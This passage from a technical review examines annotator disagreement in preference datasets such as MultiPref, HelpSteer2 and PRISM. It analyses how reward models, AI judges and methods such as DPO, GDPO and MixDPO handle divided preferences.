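In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses and either called a tie or marked one response as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They call a pair diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one of those preferences was significant. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge.

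Annotators disagree firmly less often. In the test sets, annotators had significant preferences on both sides for 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs (15%) and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs (12%).

To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories in four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the categories consistently, and they agreed moderately well. A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

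| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
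| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

A typical underspecified prompt asks the model to pretend to be a database server. One response describes what such a server does, and the other shows a command line and waits for input. Both are fair readings of the request. In a typical disagreement over verbosity, one response uses 356 words to answer whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the other uses 53.

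Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of the disagreements involve factors such as verbosity, complexity or how annotators read an unclear prompt, and that most come from individual taste rather than mistakes. The percentages for each category are rough because they come from at most 150 pairs per dataset.

### Stable tastes or unstable answers

The researchers inferred these causes by reading the prompts and responses. They did not ask the annotators for their reasons, and no annotator judged the same pair twice. Two responses to one prompt nearly always differ in length, so the researchers could attribute a disagreement to verbosity even if one annotator had clicked carelessly. The taxonomy shows what people could reasonably have disagreed about, but not how many of them would give the same answer if asked again.

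There is evidence that many annotators would not rate the same item the same way twice. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, for cases where one person had rated two nearly identical items. On a 100-point scale, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the PRISM cases and 36% of the PluriHarms cases. Some of the PluriHarms prompts were only similar, so part of that difference may be reasonable. But even when the researchers judged two prompts equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another.

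This instability does not average out, because less consistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Whether removing them would produce a better model is an open question, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge.

Both findings can be true of the same dataset, because people may have stable preferences about length and format but improvise their answers about unfamiliar harms.

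### What reward models and AI judges do with contested pairs

Ideally, a reward model would predict a clear win for one response where people agree and a narrow one where they don't. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on the majority label for each pair and some on every individual label. They measured the probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher.

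With majority labels from MultiPref, this averaged 79% for pairs on which annotators agreed and 80% for diverging pairs. Training on every label lowered these figures to 67% and 66%, leaving them nearly equal. On HelpSteer2, training on every label gave 72% for agreed pairs and 68% for diverging pairs, a small gap in the right direction.

A prediction of 66% is reasonable for a pair that splits three to one, but the reward models predicted hardly any more for unanimous pairs. They had learned roughly how much people disagree overall, but not which pairs people disagree about. A model is guaranteed to match the log-odds of each vote only if it can fit every pair separately, and these models had to generalise to new prompts. DPO uses the same logistic loss and may well have the same weakness, but the study did not train any language models with it.

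Distributional reward models, described earlier, recognise contested pairs better than ordinary Bradley–Terry models do. The researchers tested how often each model ranked a random diverging pair as more contested than a random pair on which people agree. Guessing would score 50%, and the Bradley–Terry models scored 44% to 49%. A mean-and-variance model that also learns from ties and from the strength of preferences scored 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2 without losing accuracy. A model that predicts the whole spread of 1-to-5 scores scored 65% on HelpSteer2. A developer who used these models to set contested pairs aside would still miss many of them.

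AI judges are as decisive as the reward models, even when people disagree. A language model with a widely used judging prompt picked a winner for 74% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 73% of the pairs on which people agreed. When people disagreed about whether the model should comply or refuse, the judge preferred the complying response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. The AI-judged pairs that developers use for DPO can therefore show a clear preference where people disagree.

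### Experts and crowdworkers

MultiPref can also be used to test whether the choice of annotators matters. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons. The dataset's developers assumed that annotators within each group do not vary. Jha (2026) checked this in *Whose Gold?* and found that the two experts gave different labels to 50.1% of the comparisons. The labels were response A, response B or a tie, so this figure includes cases in which only one expert chose a tie.

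Expertise may give annotators more reasons to disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental-health chatbots, describes the disagreement among its experts as "framework-based and normative rather than demographic".

With only two people in each group, a group has no majority whenever they differ, and someone has to choose a rule for those cases. The results depend heavily on it:

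| Rule when a group's two members differ | Groups' labels differ | Groups name opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the comparison out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Choose A over B, and either over a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Choose B over a tie, and a tie over A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Choose A over a tie, and a tie over B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

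Jha treats the top row as the main result because it needs no tie-breaking. It covers the 2,885 comparisons on which the experts agreed among themselves and the crowdworkers agreed among themselves. The 9.2% and the 2.5% in the row below refer to the same set of about 265 comparisons, first as a share of these 2,885 and then as a share of all 10,461. The high figures for the rules that favour A are partly artificial, because annotators chose B far more often than A and these rules assign many split votes to the less popular response.

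Even the 9.2% does not prove that experts and crowdworkers want different things. If all four annotators came from a single population in which 80% prefer one response, the two pairs would still choose opposite winners in 11% of the comparisons where each pair agreed internally. Comparing the real groups with random regroupings of the same four people would show how much of the difference comes from expertise. The same limitation applies to MT-Bench, a set of human judgements of chatbots, in which the benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparable cases.

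The six models in MultiPref ranked in the same order under expert and crowd labels, because opposite verdicts on individual pairs largely cancel out in a model's overall win rate. Jha warns against relying on this. Changing the group typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and two of the models were only 0.8 points apart. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the samples. With ten models spread over the same range, the estimated chance of at least one changing rank is 86%.

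A method such as DPO learns from individual pairs, so the choice of annotators might affect it more. *Whose Gold?* raises this possibility for reward models but does not test it. Scattered reversals could cancel out in training too, as the model generalises across similar prompts, but reversals clustered on one kind of response, such as refusals, would not. Jha found that three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. The same judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two responses swapped places.

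### Why there is so little evidence

To study disagreement, researchers need data in which several people judged the same pair and each person's answer was recorded. Jha looked for other datasets to analyse and had to rule out two of the best known.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from many countries, collected detailed profiles and encouraged them to discuss values and controversies with 21 language models. But participants wrote their own prompts and rated the responses in their own conversations, so the study wasn't designed to have two people rate the same item. If a religious and a secular participant give different ratings, they may have asked different questions or received different answers, so the ratings alone don't show that they disagree.

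The researchers partly got round this by grouping prompts with the same meaning, such as those from seven religious and seven irreligious participants who all asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed within these groups. The researchers also calculated that the most popular model would be a US participant's first choice among the four on offer only 45% of the time. This figure is consistent with real differences in taste, but it compares whole models over varied conversations, so it can't be used to identify a disputed answer.

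Several people did judge each response in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), but the standard release gives only combined scores, and the developers removed much of the disagreement first. If the first three annotators differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more scored the response, and the developers kept the three scores closest together. The vendor removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. The developers then dropped about 10% of the samples because the scores were still too far apart. Altogether, they excluded about half of the annotations.

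Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Clearer guidelines account for some of the rise, but deleting the scores that disagree also raises agreement automatically. Wang and colleagues recognise that differences can come from "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences", so they tolerated gaps of up to two points. The standard release leaves out the larger conflicts, so they are missing from the training data of any model trained on it.

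In newer datasets, more people judge the same prompts. *Community Alignment*, a set of 233,319 comparisons from five countries, includes more than 2,500 prompts that at least ten people judged. For its CoVal dataset, OpenAI had about 1,000 participants from 19 countries rank several responses to each prompt, and offers the results as a tool for understanding disagreement.

### Style and values

Disagreement about style is weak evidence that averaging preferences fails. If 70% of users like long answers and DPO makes nearly every answer long, the other 30% lose something, but they can ask for a shorter reply. The model's ability to follow that request matters more than whether its default matches the population's preferences. Complexity is a partial exception, because a beginner who gets an explanation written for experts may not know what to ask for instead.

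When a prompt is underspecified, a model could ask what the user meant or answer both readings. If it instead reproduced a 70/30 split between two readings, many users would get an answer to a question they didn't ask. Training on pairs can teach the model to ask or to answer both readings only if the pairs include such responses.

Conflicts over values are harder to resolve on request, since one person's preferred answer may be something another person thinks the model should never say. The taxonomy has no category for political or moral disagreement. The closest categories are safety and the two comparisons involving refusals. Together, these three account for at most 41% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref, or about 16% of all its pairs. In HelpSteer2, the same sum is about 1% of all pairs. The difference is probably due to the prompts, since MultiPref includes some from a dataset about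 harmful requests, while HelpSteer2 draws mainly on conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share.

These low figures also depend on which responses people could choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced *Community Alignment*, reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers offered them responses written or selected to express different values, such as religious or secular comfort for someone grieving. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models each wrote four responses to the same everyday prompts, only 15% of the sets contained a response that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. Annotators who see four secular answers can disagree only about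 their length and tone, so a dataset that shows mostly stylistic disagreement may come from people whose values differ deeply.

A forced choice can also make a conflict look worse than it is. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether responses to 107 prompts were acceptable. Each prompt had three responses and was judged by three people. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the responses. For example, a question about the year of Malaysia's independence can be answered with 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. However, participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two that a majority accepted. The 79% figure is therefore evidence that people were generally tolerant, not that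 they held distinct cultural viewpoints. This tolerance still matters for training, because choosing the majority's favourite does little harm to the others if they also find it acceptable.

### When pooling overrides someone

Whether pooling annotators' answers wrongs anybody also depends on why developers asked them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can have and argues that each calls for its own way of choosing people and combining their answers.

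Under the extension model, annotators try to answer as the developers would. OpenAI's team took this approach with InstructGPT, writing that the model was being aligned to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". On this view, an annotator who disagrees has misunderstood the task. Pooling annotators' answers removes the error, and the developers can overrule any annotator.

Under the evidence model, annotators supply information that the developers lack. If the question is factual, such as whether a stated drug dose is correct, a majority is usually more reliable than an individual. If 11 people each have an independent 70% chance of being right, their majority is right 92% of the time. DPO's tendency to turn a 70/30 vote into near-certainty is an advantage here. But if the question is what a community finds offensive, the developers need to know how opinion splits, and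 Coyne considers a simple yes or no inappropriate. SFT would preserve that split better than DPO at its usual settings.

Under the authority model, annotators have a right to decide because they represent the people the decision affects. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. This approach requires a random or representative group of annotators and developers who agree to be bound by the result. It makes no sense to remove annotators for disagreeing with the developers or with one another.

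Coyne recommends giving annotators different roles depending on the question. Developers may settle matters of style themselves because the product is theirs, while a representative group should decide how a model handles political controversy. On this view, developers may settle the most common disagreements in *Diverging Preferences* as they like. Even if developers are entitled to decide, average welfare can fall if they decide badly.

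HelpSteer2 removed annotators who often disagreed with others. This would suit a project that uses annotators as extensions of its designers, but it would defeat the purpose of one that claimed to represent the public. Coyne adds that developers who claim to represent the public while keeping control may appear to shift responsibility for the model's behaviour onto the annotators.

Few existing datasets could support a claim to authority. The 189 people who labelled MultiPref were workers on an online platform, and the roughly 1,000 who labelled HelpSteer2 were US contractors for a data vendor. PRISM includes samples matched to the US and British censuses by age, sex and ethnicity, but its participants did not vote on the same questions. Coyne finds that the original DPO and IPO papers fit any of the three models because they take the preference data as given.

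Even with a representative group, majority rule needs to be justified. A common defence, which Coyne cites, is that people who lose one vote have a fair chance of winning others. That is true for someone who likes short answers but shares the majority's taste in most other things, but not for a group that loses on every question that matters to it. If the labels were anonymous, researchers couldn't tell from them that the same people keep losing.

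## Experiments that train one model on a divided population

In theory, a model trained with SFT reproduces a split in the labels, while one trained with DPO at its usual settings almost always favours the larger side. Testing this requires data with a known split, which most preference datasets lack. Researchers therefore usually construct the conflict from survey answers or simulated users, or use posts that several people have labelled.

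### Survey opinions from three countries

Yao and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of SFT and DPO. They started from GlobalOpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice survey questions on world affairs with the share of each country's respondents who gave each answer. GPT-3.5 rephrased every question as small talk in several styles and wrote a reply for each answer option. The researchers put a marker for one of six levels of agreement and a short statement of the opinion before each reply in the training data, so that they could read the model's opinion without interpreting its prose. They trained separate models for the United States (469 questions), Pakistan (219) and South Africa (162).

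The preference pairs were made from the country's answers, without anyone comparing the replies. In each pair, the accepted opinion was drawn at random in proportion to those answers, and the rejected one was drawn at random from the remaining options. An answer that 56% of respondents gave is therefore the accepted one in about 56% of the pairs for that question.

The models were GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters, 2019) and Pythia-2.8B (2023). Each went through 40 passes of SFT and then 20 of DPO with β = 0.1. They can show how a loss function affects a split in preferences, but both are far weaker than the assistants people use in 2026, so they are a poor guide to how a modern assistant would answer.

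Yao and colleagues measured the gap between the model's opinions and the country's with the Jensen–Shannon distance. It averages the KL divergence of each distribution from the midpoint between them and takes the square root. Identical distributions have a distance of zero. For a question that splits 70/30, a model that answers 78/22 is at a distance of about 0.06, one that answers 85/15 is at 0.13, and one that always gives the majority's answer is at 0.34. (These figures use natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms make them about a fifth larger.)

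| Average distance from the country's opinions | SFT | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pythia-2.8B, Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| Pythia-2.8B, South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |
| GPT-2 Large, United States | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| GPT-2 Large, Pakistan | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| GPT-2 Large, South Africa | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |

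The last column shows GDPO, the method Yao and colleagues propose. In all six cases, DPO moved the model away from the split that SFT had partly learned. Most of the increase in distance came early in DPO training. The researchers kept the checkpoint that did best on their evaluation set, but they cannot have chosen it by distance, because the model had a smaller distance before DPO began.

### What the formula predicts for these pairs

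The way Yao and colleagues drew the pairs makes it possible to calculate DPO's ideal result. Suppose a share pᵢ of a country holds opinion i and a share pⱼ holds opinion j. Pairs that accept i and reject j then occur in proportion to pᵢ, and pairs the other way round in proportion to pⱼ. The log-odds are log(pᵢ / pⱼ), which a Bradley–Terry model can match exactly for every pair of opinions at once. DPO's lowest point is therefore

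π(i) proportional to π_ref(i) · pᵢ^(1/β)

One survey question asks how well the European Union has responded to climate change, and 56% of respondents said "somewhat good job", 24% "somewhat bad job", 8% "very bad job" and 6% "very good job", while 6% gave no opinion. If the reference model has learned these shares from SFT, DPO at β = 0.1 raises them to the eleventh power, and "somewhat good job" makes up 99.99% of the answers. At β = 1, it would make up 81%. Training at β = 1 from a reference model that gives each opinion equally often would reproduce the survey's shares. Yao and colleagues trained such a balanced SFT model for comparison, but they report DPO only at β = 0.1.

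A model that always answered "somewhat good job" to this question would be at a distance of 0.43, so DPO's average distances are about what a collapse onto the majority's answer would produce. However, we can't tell from a distance which opinions gained probability. After DPO, GPT-2 Large answered this question with "about right", which was not one of the survey's options. Pythia's opinion marker and its statement of the opinion matched in 99% of its US answers after SFT but in only 90% after DPO. Both findings fit the earlier point that the DPO loss doesn't stop probability from moving to responses nobody judged.

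The margins are better evidence about direction. Yao and colleagues tracked the accepted reply's implied reward minus the rejected reply's, separately for pairs where the accepted opinion was the country's most common one (the majority margin) and pairs where it was the least common (the minority margin). During DPO training, the majority margin grew in both models, while the minority margin stayed negative and fell further.

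The log-odds formula predicts this too. In the climate question, the ideal gap between "somewhat good job" and "very bad job" is log(56/8), or 1.95, so the margin should fall to −1.95 for a pair in which "very bad job" is the accepted answer. More or better optimisation would not prevent this fall, which Yao and colleagues describe as DPO struggling to optimise minority preferences.

### Predicting the opinion before writing the reply

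GDPO, short for group distributional preference optimisation, divides the task in two. The model first predicts an opinion and then writes a reply that expresses it. The loss for a prompt x has a part for each step:

GDPO loss = [KL divergence between the model's opinion shares and the survey's − log π(opinion | x)] + [DPO loss for the reply, given the opinion]

All the disagreement is in the first bracket, which trains the model directly on the survey's percentages. The second bracket contains none, because once the model has written "very bad job", a reply consistent with that is better than one that praises the EU, whatever the population thinks.

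Yao and colleagues also trained models on each part alone. The first part narrowed the distance considerably, and the second did not. The improvement over DPO in the table therefore comes from the first part, a supervised loss on the same quantity that the distance measures. This result is good evidence that a model can learn a distribution of opinions if developers supply one, but weak evidence that GDPO learns better from preference pairs.

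The replies were less accurate than the opinion markers. GPT-4o judged that Pythia's reply expressed the opinion in the preceding marker in 58% of US cases after GDPO, and in 47% after either SFT or DPO. A user who reads only the replies may therefore see a different spread of opinion from the one in the table. Yao and colleagues also print one GDPO reply to the climate question that gives the "very bad job" view held by 8%, which shows that the model can express this view but not how often it does.

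The film-review test used human-written text. For 692 films, the model saw the title, genre and plot, gave a rating from one to five stars, and wrote a review to match. The accepted response was a real Amazon review, and the rejected one was a review of the same film with a different rating. GDPO came closest to the actual spread of ratings in both models, and its reviews matched their ratings most often.

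These pairs do not record votes either, because a reviewer who gives a film four stars has not said that four-star reviews are better. The sampling also distorts the split, because common ratings appear often among the rejected reviews as well as the accepted ones. For one documentary, 53% of reviews gave five stars and 29% gave four, so there were 1.8 times as many five-star reviews. In pairs of a five-star and a four-star review drawn this way, the five-star review is accepted only 1.5 times as often as the four-star one. The sampling would therefore change DPO's ideal output even if the audience's opinions stayed the same.

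GDPO requires data that record which opinion each response expresses, and ordinary preference data don't include this. As a possible remedy, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the disagreement behind 300 random pairs from Anthropic's data. This produced 23 recurring statements, such as that a model should not promote illegal or harmful activities. Each choice between responses could then be treated as agreement or disagreement with a statement. GDPO also requires a separate model for each population, so the US model represents the spread of opinion in the US but not in any other country.

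### Protecting the smaller group

Two studies from 2024 tried to stop training from neglecting any one group. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) replaces DPO's average loss with the loss of the group whose loss is currently highest. This is the same as training on a weighted sum of the groups' losses and shifting weight towards the group that is doing worst. The method works with either the DPO or the IPO loss.

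One experiment tested the IPO version of the method on GlobalOpinionQA with Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model. It treated Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan as separate groups, with at most about 800 examples each. For the worst-served country, the method had a lower loss than ordinary IPO and ranked the accepted answer first more often.

The prompt in this method includes the group's name, so the model can learn a separate answer for each group, and Nigerian and Japanese labels don't contradict each other. The countries still compete for influence over the same parameters, and extra weight helps a group that would otherwise contribute too little to training. The experiment does not test what happens when the model has to give everyone the same answer.

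The group with the highest loss is also not always the group the model serves worst. If a group splits evenly on a question, its DPO loss cannot fall below 0.69, whereas the loss for a group that splits 95 to 5 can fall to 0.20. Minimising the largest loss may therefore shift weight to a group whose members disagree with each other, even if the model already serves that group as well as any single answer could.

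Chakraborty and colleagues tested their max-min objective with RLHF, not DPO. In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the preference pairs came from a simulated group that wanted positive film reviews, and 20% came from one that wanted short reviews. A model trained with a single reward wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short. The max-min model wrote positive, short reviews.

The two groups' preferences in this experiment don't conflict. The majority was indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment, so a short, positive review suits everyone. The pooled labels should also have favoured such reviews. Between two equally positive reviews, the majority splits evenly and the minority picks the shorter one, so the shorter one gets 60% of the labels. With a small β, RLHF's ideal model would favour the shorter review even more strongly. The single-reward model probably failed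 to produce such reviews because of how it learned or optimised the reward, since pooling the labels doesn't by itself explain the result.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating two groups of annotators who had different preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the ratio of the two groups. The table gives results for the first of their three pairs of groups. Reward accuracy is how often the single reward model matched a group's choices. Win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by that group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

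| Larger group : smaller group | Reward accuracy, larger | Reward accuracy, smaller | Win rate, larger | Win rate, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min objective | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

In theory, once the majority has determined the order of two scores, a larger majority widens the gap between them but can't change their order. The measured reward accuracy fits this closely. With a two-to-one majority, the reward model did slightly worse than guessing for the smaller group, and making the majority five times larger reduced accuracy for that group by only seven more points.

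The win rates are less reliable because they come from 50 prompts, which gives each a standard error of about seven percentage points. The max-min model also has only one result for each pair of groups, apparently from the even mixture, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 row. Against that row, it gained 8 points for the second group, and 2 and 3 points in the other two pairs. The much larger differences from the 10:1 row reflect both the objective and the additional labels from the smaller group.

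### Evenly split posts

*RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026) uses data in which people really did disagree. The task is to decide whether a social media post is sexist, and six annotators labelled each of 6,920 posts in English and Spanish. For DPO, the majority's label (yes or no) became the chosen response and the opposite label the rejected one. The evaluation measures agreement with the majority, so a method can ignore the minority without lowering its score.

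By this standard, DPO and SFT were equally good. Training GPT-4o on all 5,536 posts in the training set raised its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed and false detections, from 0.724 to 0.821 with DPO and 0.820 with SFT. However, the SFT model's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. On the half of the test posts where each model was most confident, the SFT model was right 95.1% of the time and the DPO model 87.6%, although their accuracy on all posts was nearly the same. DPO's tendency to sharpen preferences could explain this difference, but the figures come from one run of each method.

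Wang and colleagues also trained models only on the 665 posts that split the annotators three to three. The three-billion-parameter Qwen model had a DPO training loss of 0.693, or log 2, which is the loss at the start of every DPO run and the loss of a model that has learned no preference. Llama's loss was within 0.01 of this.

The even splits do seem to be the reason. The run was short, at about 42 updates, but an even shorter run on 554 unanimous posts brought the loss down to 0.638. The result does not directly test the formula for an even vote, though, because each post appeared once, with one label, which a model could in principle have memorised. The loss stayed at log 2 because nothing in the text predicted which label a tied post would get. Wang and colleagues do not give their rule for breaking ties, but the labels were probably mixed, because a model could easily have learned a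 rule that gave every tied post the same label.

Training GPT-4o on the tied posts alone lowered F1 from 0.724 to 0.653. With 554 posts to train on, however, models trained without tied posts did no better than models trained on a random selection, about 12% of which were ties. Arbitrary labels on a small part of the data seem to cancel out across similar posts, much as one would expect from the theory when each prompt has a single label.

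In another test, closer to how most preference data arise, Wang and colleagues replaced each majority label with the vote of one randomly chosen annotator, which reversed 17% of the labels in the random selection of 554 posts. Training on those posts with majority labels had raised F1 by 2.1 points for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen. Switching to individual votes lowered it by 1.7 and 0.4 points, so it may have removed much of the benefit, but a larger training set would be needed to tell.

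Minority ratings can matter more when the aim is to avoid harm. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compares five ways of turning conflicting ratings into training data by how much each reduces a model's toxicity. Keeping every rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, taking the majority vote by 0.158, picking one rating at random by 0.146, and using only items with full consensus by 0.039. The study concludes that disagreement carries a useful signal. The amount of data may also contribute, since requiring consensus discards every contested item and leaves less to learn from. Because a lower toxicity score always counts as better, the result does not show whether the model represented the raters' different views.

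### Treating disagreement as error

Some newer methods assume that a label which contradicts the others is probably wrong. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares each label with the preference the model has learned so far. It treats a label that fits this preference as probably clean, one that strongly contradicts it as probably reversed, and one for which the model has little preference either way as probably a tie. Each pair gets a weight for each of these three cases, and the weights are used to mix ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a loss that discourages a large gap between the two responses. Training begins with ordinary DPO so that the model has learned some preferences before they are used to assess the labels.

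This makes sense for mistakes. When Cho and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 20% of the pairs, the average weight on "reversed" was 0.47 for the swapped pairs and 0.20 for the others. In another test, they replaced up to 30% of the pairs with ties. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% with no added ties to 68.5% with 30% replaced.

The same mechanism works against a minority with a settled view. Once the model has begun to favour coffee because 70% of annotators do, a tea drinker's label contradicts the model, and PLC-DPO trains partly on the opposite of what that person chose. Ordinary DPO counts the label as given, so its gap stops at the log-odds. Reversing some of the minority's labels would push the gap further towards the majority.

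The tie weight could in principle protect contested pairs by keeping the model neutral on them. Cho and colleagues checked this on MultiPref, using a model not trained on that dataset. The average tie weight was 0.081 for 4,413 unanimous pairs, 0.090 for 4,774 divided ones and 0.100 for 1,274 on which most annotators chose a tie. These averages rise in the expected order, and the differences are far too large to be chance, but they are so small that a divided pair gets almost the same treatment as a unanimous one. Similarly, the ordinary reward models in *Diverging Preferences* barely distinguished the two kinds of pair.

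*RE-PO* (2025) applies the same idea to people. It estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives less weight to those whose labels fit the model poorly. On MultiPref, this raised Llama-3-8B's win rate from 36.7% with DPO to 41.1%, and Mistral-7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%. These win rates are from AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness that corrects for answer length. The method rated most annotators as reliable and gave less weight to a sizeable minority. Those annotators could be careless workers or people with unusual but consistent tastes, and a single score for helpfulness can't distinguish them.

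### Letting the strength of preferences vary

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, keep every label but assume that some express a stronger preference than others. DPO multiplies the difference between two log-probability ratios by a fixed β. MixDPO draws β from a distribution, either log-normal or gamma, and averages the resulting probabilities:

MixDPO loss = −log( average over β of σ(β × difference) )

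The model learns the shape of this distribution along with its answers. Every β is positive, so for a given pair, all the simulated annotators lean towards the same answer and differ only in how strongly. The method therefore cannot represent a population in which some people prefer coffee and others prefer tea. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aim to model variation in how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality.

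For a split vote, the change makes sharpening worse, if anything. The logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger, so averaging over several values of β gives a prediction closer to 50% than using their mean would. The model therefore needs a larger difference between the two responses to predict a 70% majority than DPO with the same average β does. The minority's answer would be even rarer at the minimum of the loss.

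The experiments trained Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B on PRISM, *Community Alignment* and Anthropic's data. GPT-4 Turbo compared the answers with the SFT model's. For Pythia on PRISM, the win rate was 51.1% for DPO, 59.6% for the log-normal version and 62.3% for the gamma version. But on Anthropic's data, the gamma version was 11 points worse than DPO for Pythia and 17 points worse for Llama.

Imai and colleagues also measured the margin, meaning how much more probable the trained models made the preferred response than the rejected one, for groups by age, gender, education and employment. With Llama trained by DPO, education groups with fewer comparisons tended to have smaller margins, a difference that an overall average hides. With Pythia on PRISM, MixDPO increased the margins for groups across all these categories. This suggests that no group did worse so that another could do better,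 but PRISM participants rated answers in their own conversations, so the groups were seldom in direct conflict. A method could also raise every group's margin just by moving the model further towards the labels.

The learned spread of β was generally largest for *Community Alignment* and smallest for Anthropic's data. Imai and colleagues interpret this spread as a measure of how varied the preferences in a dataset are. That interpretation is uncertain because the loss contains β only as a multiplier of the difference between responses, so a change in the learned values may also reflect how far the model's probabilities have moved.

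### How strong the DPO baselines are

In nearly all of these studies, the researchers comparing a method with DPO are the ones proposing that method. That doesn't make the results wrong, but it gives them more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. The gains often shrink when someone else runs the test. *RE-PO* reports improvements over DPO on both AI-labelled data and MultiPref. When Cho and colleagues trained RE-PO as a rival to their own method, it did no better than DPO, winning 48% of comparisons on AI-labelled data and 49% across all 57 of their tests.

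*MixDPO* reports DPO's win rate for Pythia on PRISM as 51.1% in its main results but 58.7% in the full results in its appendix. Using the appendix figures reduces the gamma version's lead over DPO from 11.2 points to 5.3. Also in the appendix, a log-normal version with its distribution fixed in advance scored 63.5%, while the version that learned its distribution scored 61.0% at the paper's preferred learning rate. Some of the gain over DPO may therefore not come from learning how preferences vary.

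Chance also affects the results. Cho and colleagues trained models using DPO with three random seeds and compared the results with one fixed DPO run. On the 80 prompts of the Vicuna test, the win rate averaged 41% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, even though the method was the same. Yao and colleagues report no repeated runs, but chance is a less likely explanation for their result because DPO increased the distance in both models and all three countries.

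The choice of β is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know how DPO changes a split. Yao and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Imai and colleagues all used the common default of 0.1. The results from the three countries go in the direction the formula predicts, but they do not test its other predictions, that the distortion should shrink as β grows and depend on the reference model in a precise way. None of these studies trains DPO at several values of β on the same divided labels and counts how often the model gives each side's answer. That experiment would need only a few more runs with Yao and colleagues' pairs and their evenly balanced SFT model.

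## Experiments in which the model is told, or trained for, one side

When people disagree, training on their pooled data gives a model contradictory answers to similar prompts and no way to tell whose answer is wanted. Developers can avoid this by stating the wanted preference in the prompt or by training a separate model for each side. Each prompt or model then has one right answer, so training no longer averages the two sides' preferences. In theory, both SFT and DPO can then learn either side.

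### A preference stated in the prompt

Preference-paired fine-tuning (PFT), a method from 2026, trains one model to take either side of a conflict on request. Its developers say it handles contradictory preferences better than SFT and DPO. They tested it on Value Conflict Dilemma, a set of 4,652 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o wrote about everyday decisions. Each question involves one of four contrasts: risk-taking or caution, competition or collaboration, immediate or delayed reward, and intuition or analysis. A question might be about whether to leave a steady job for a start-up. The prompt specifies which side to take, and an answer is correct if it is on that side.

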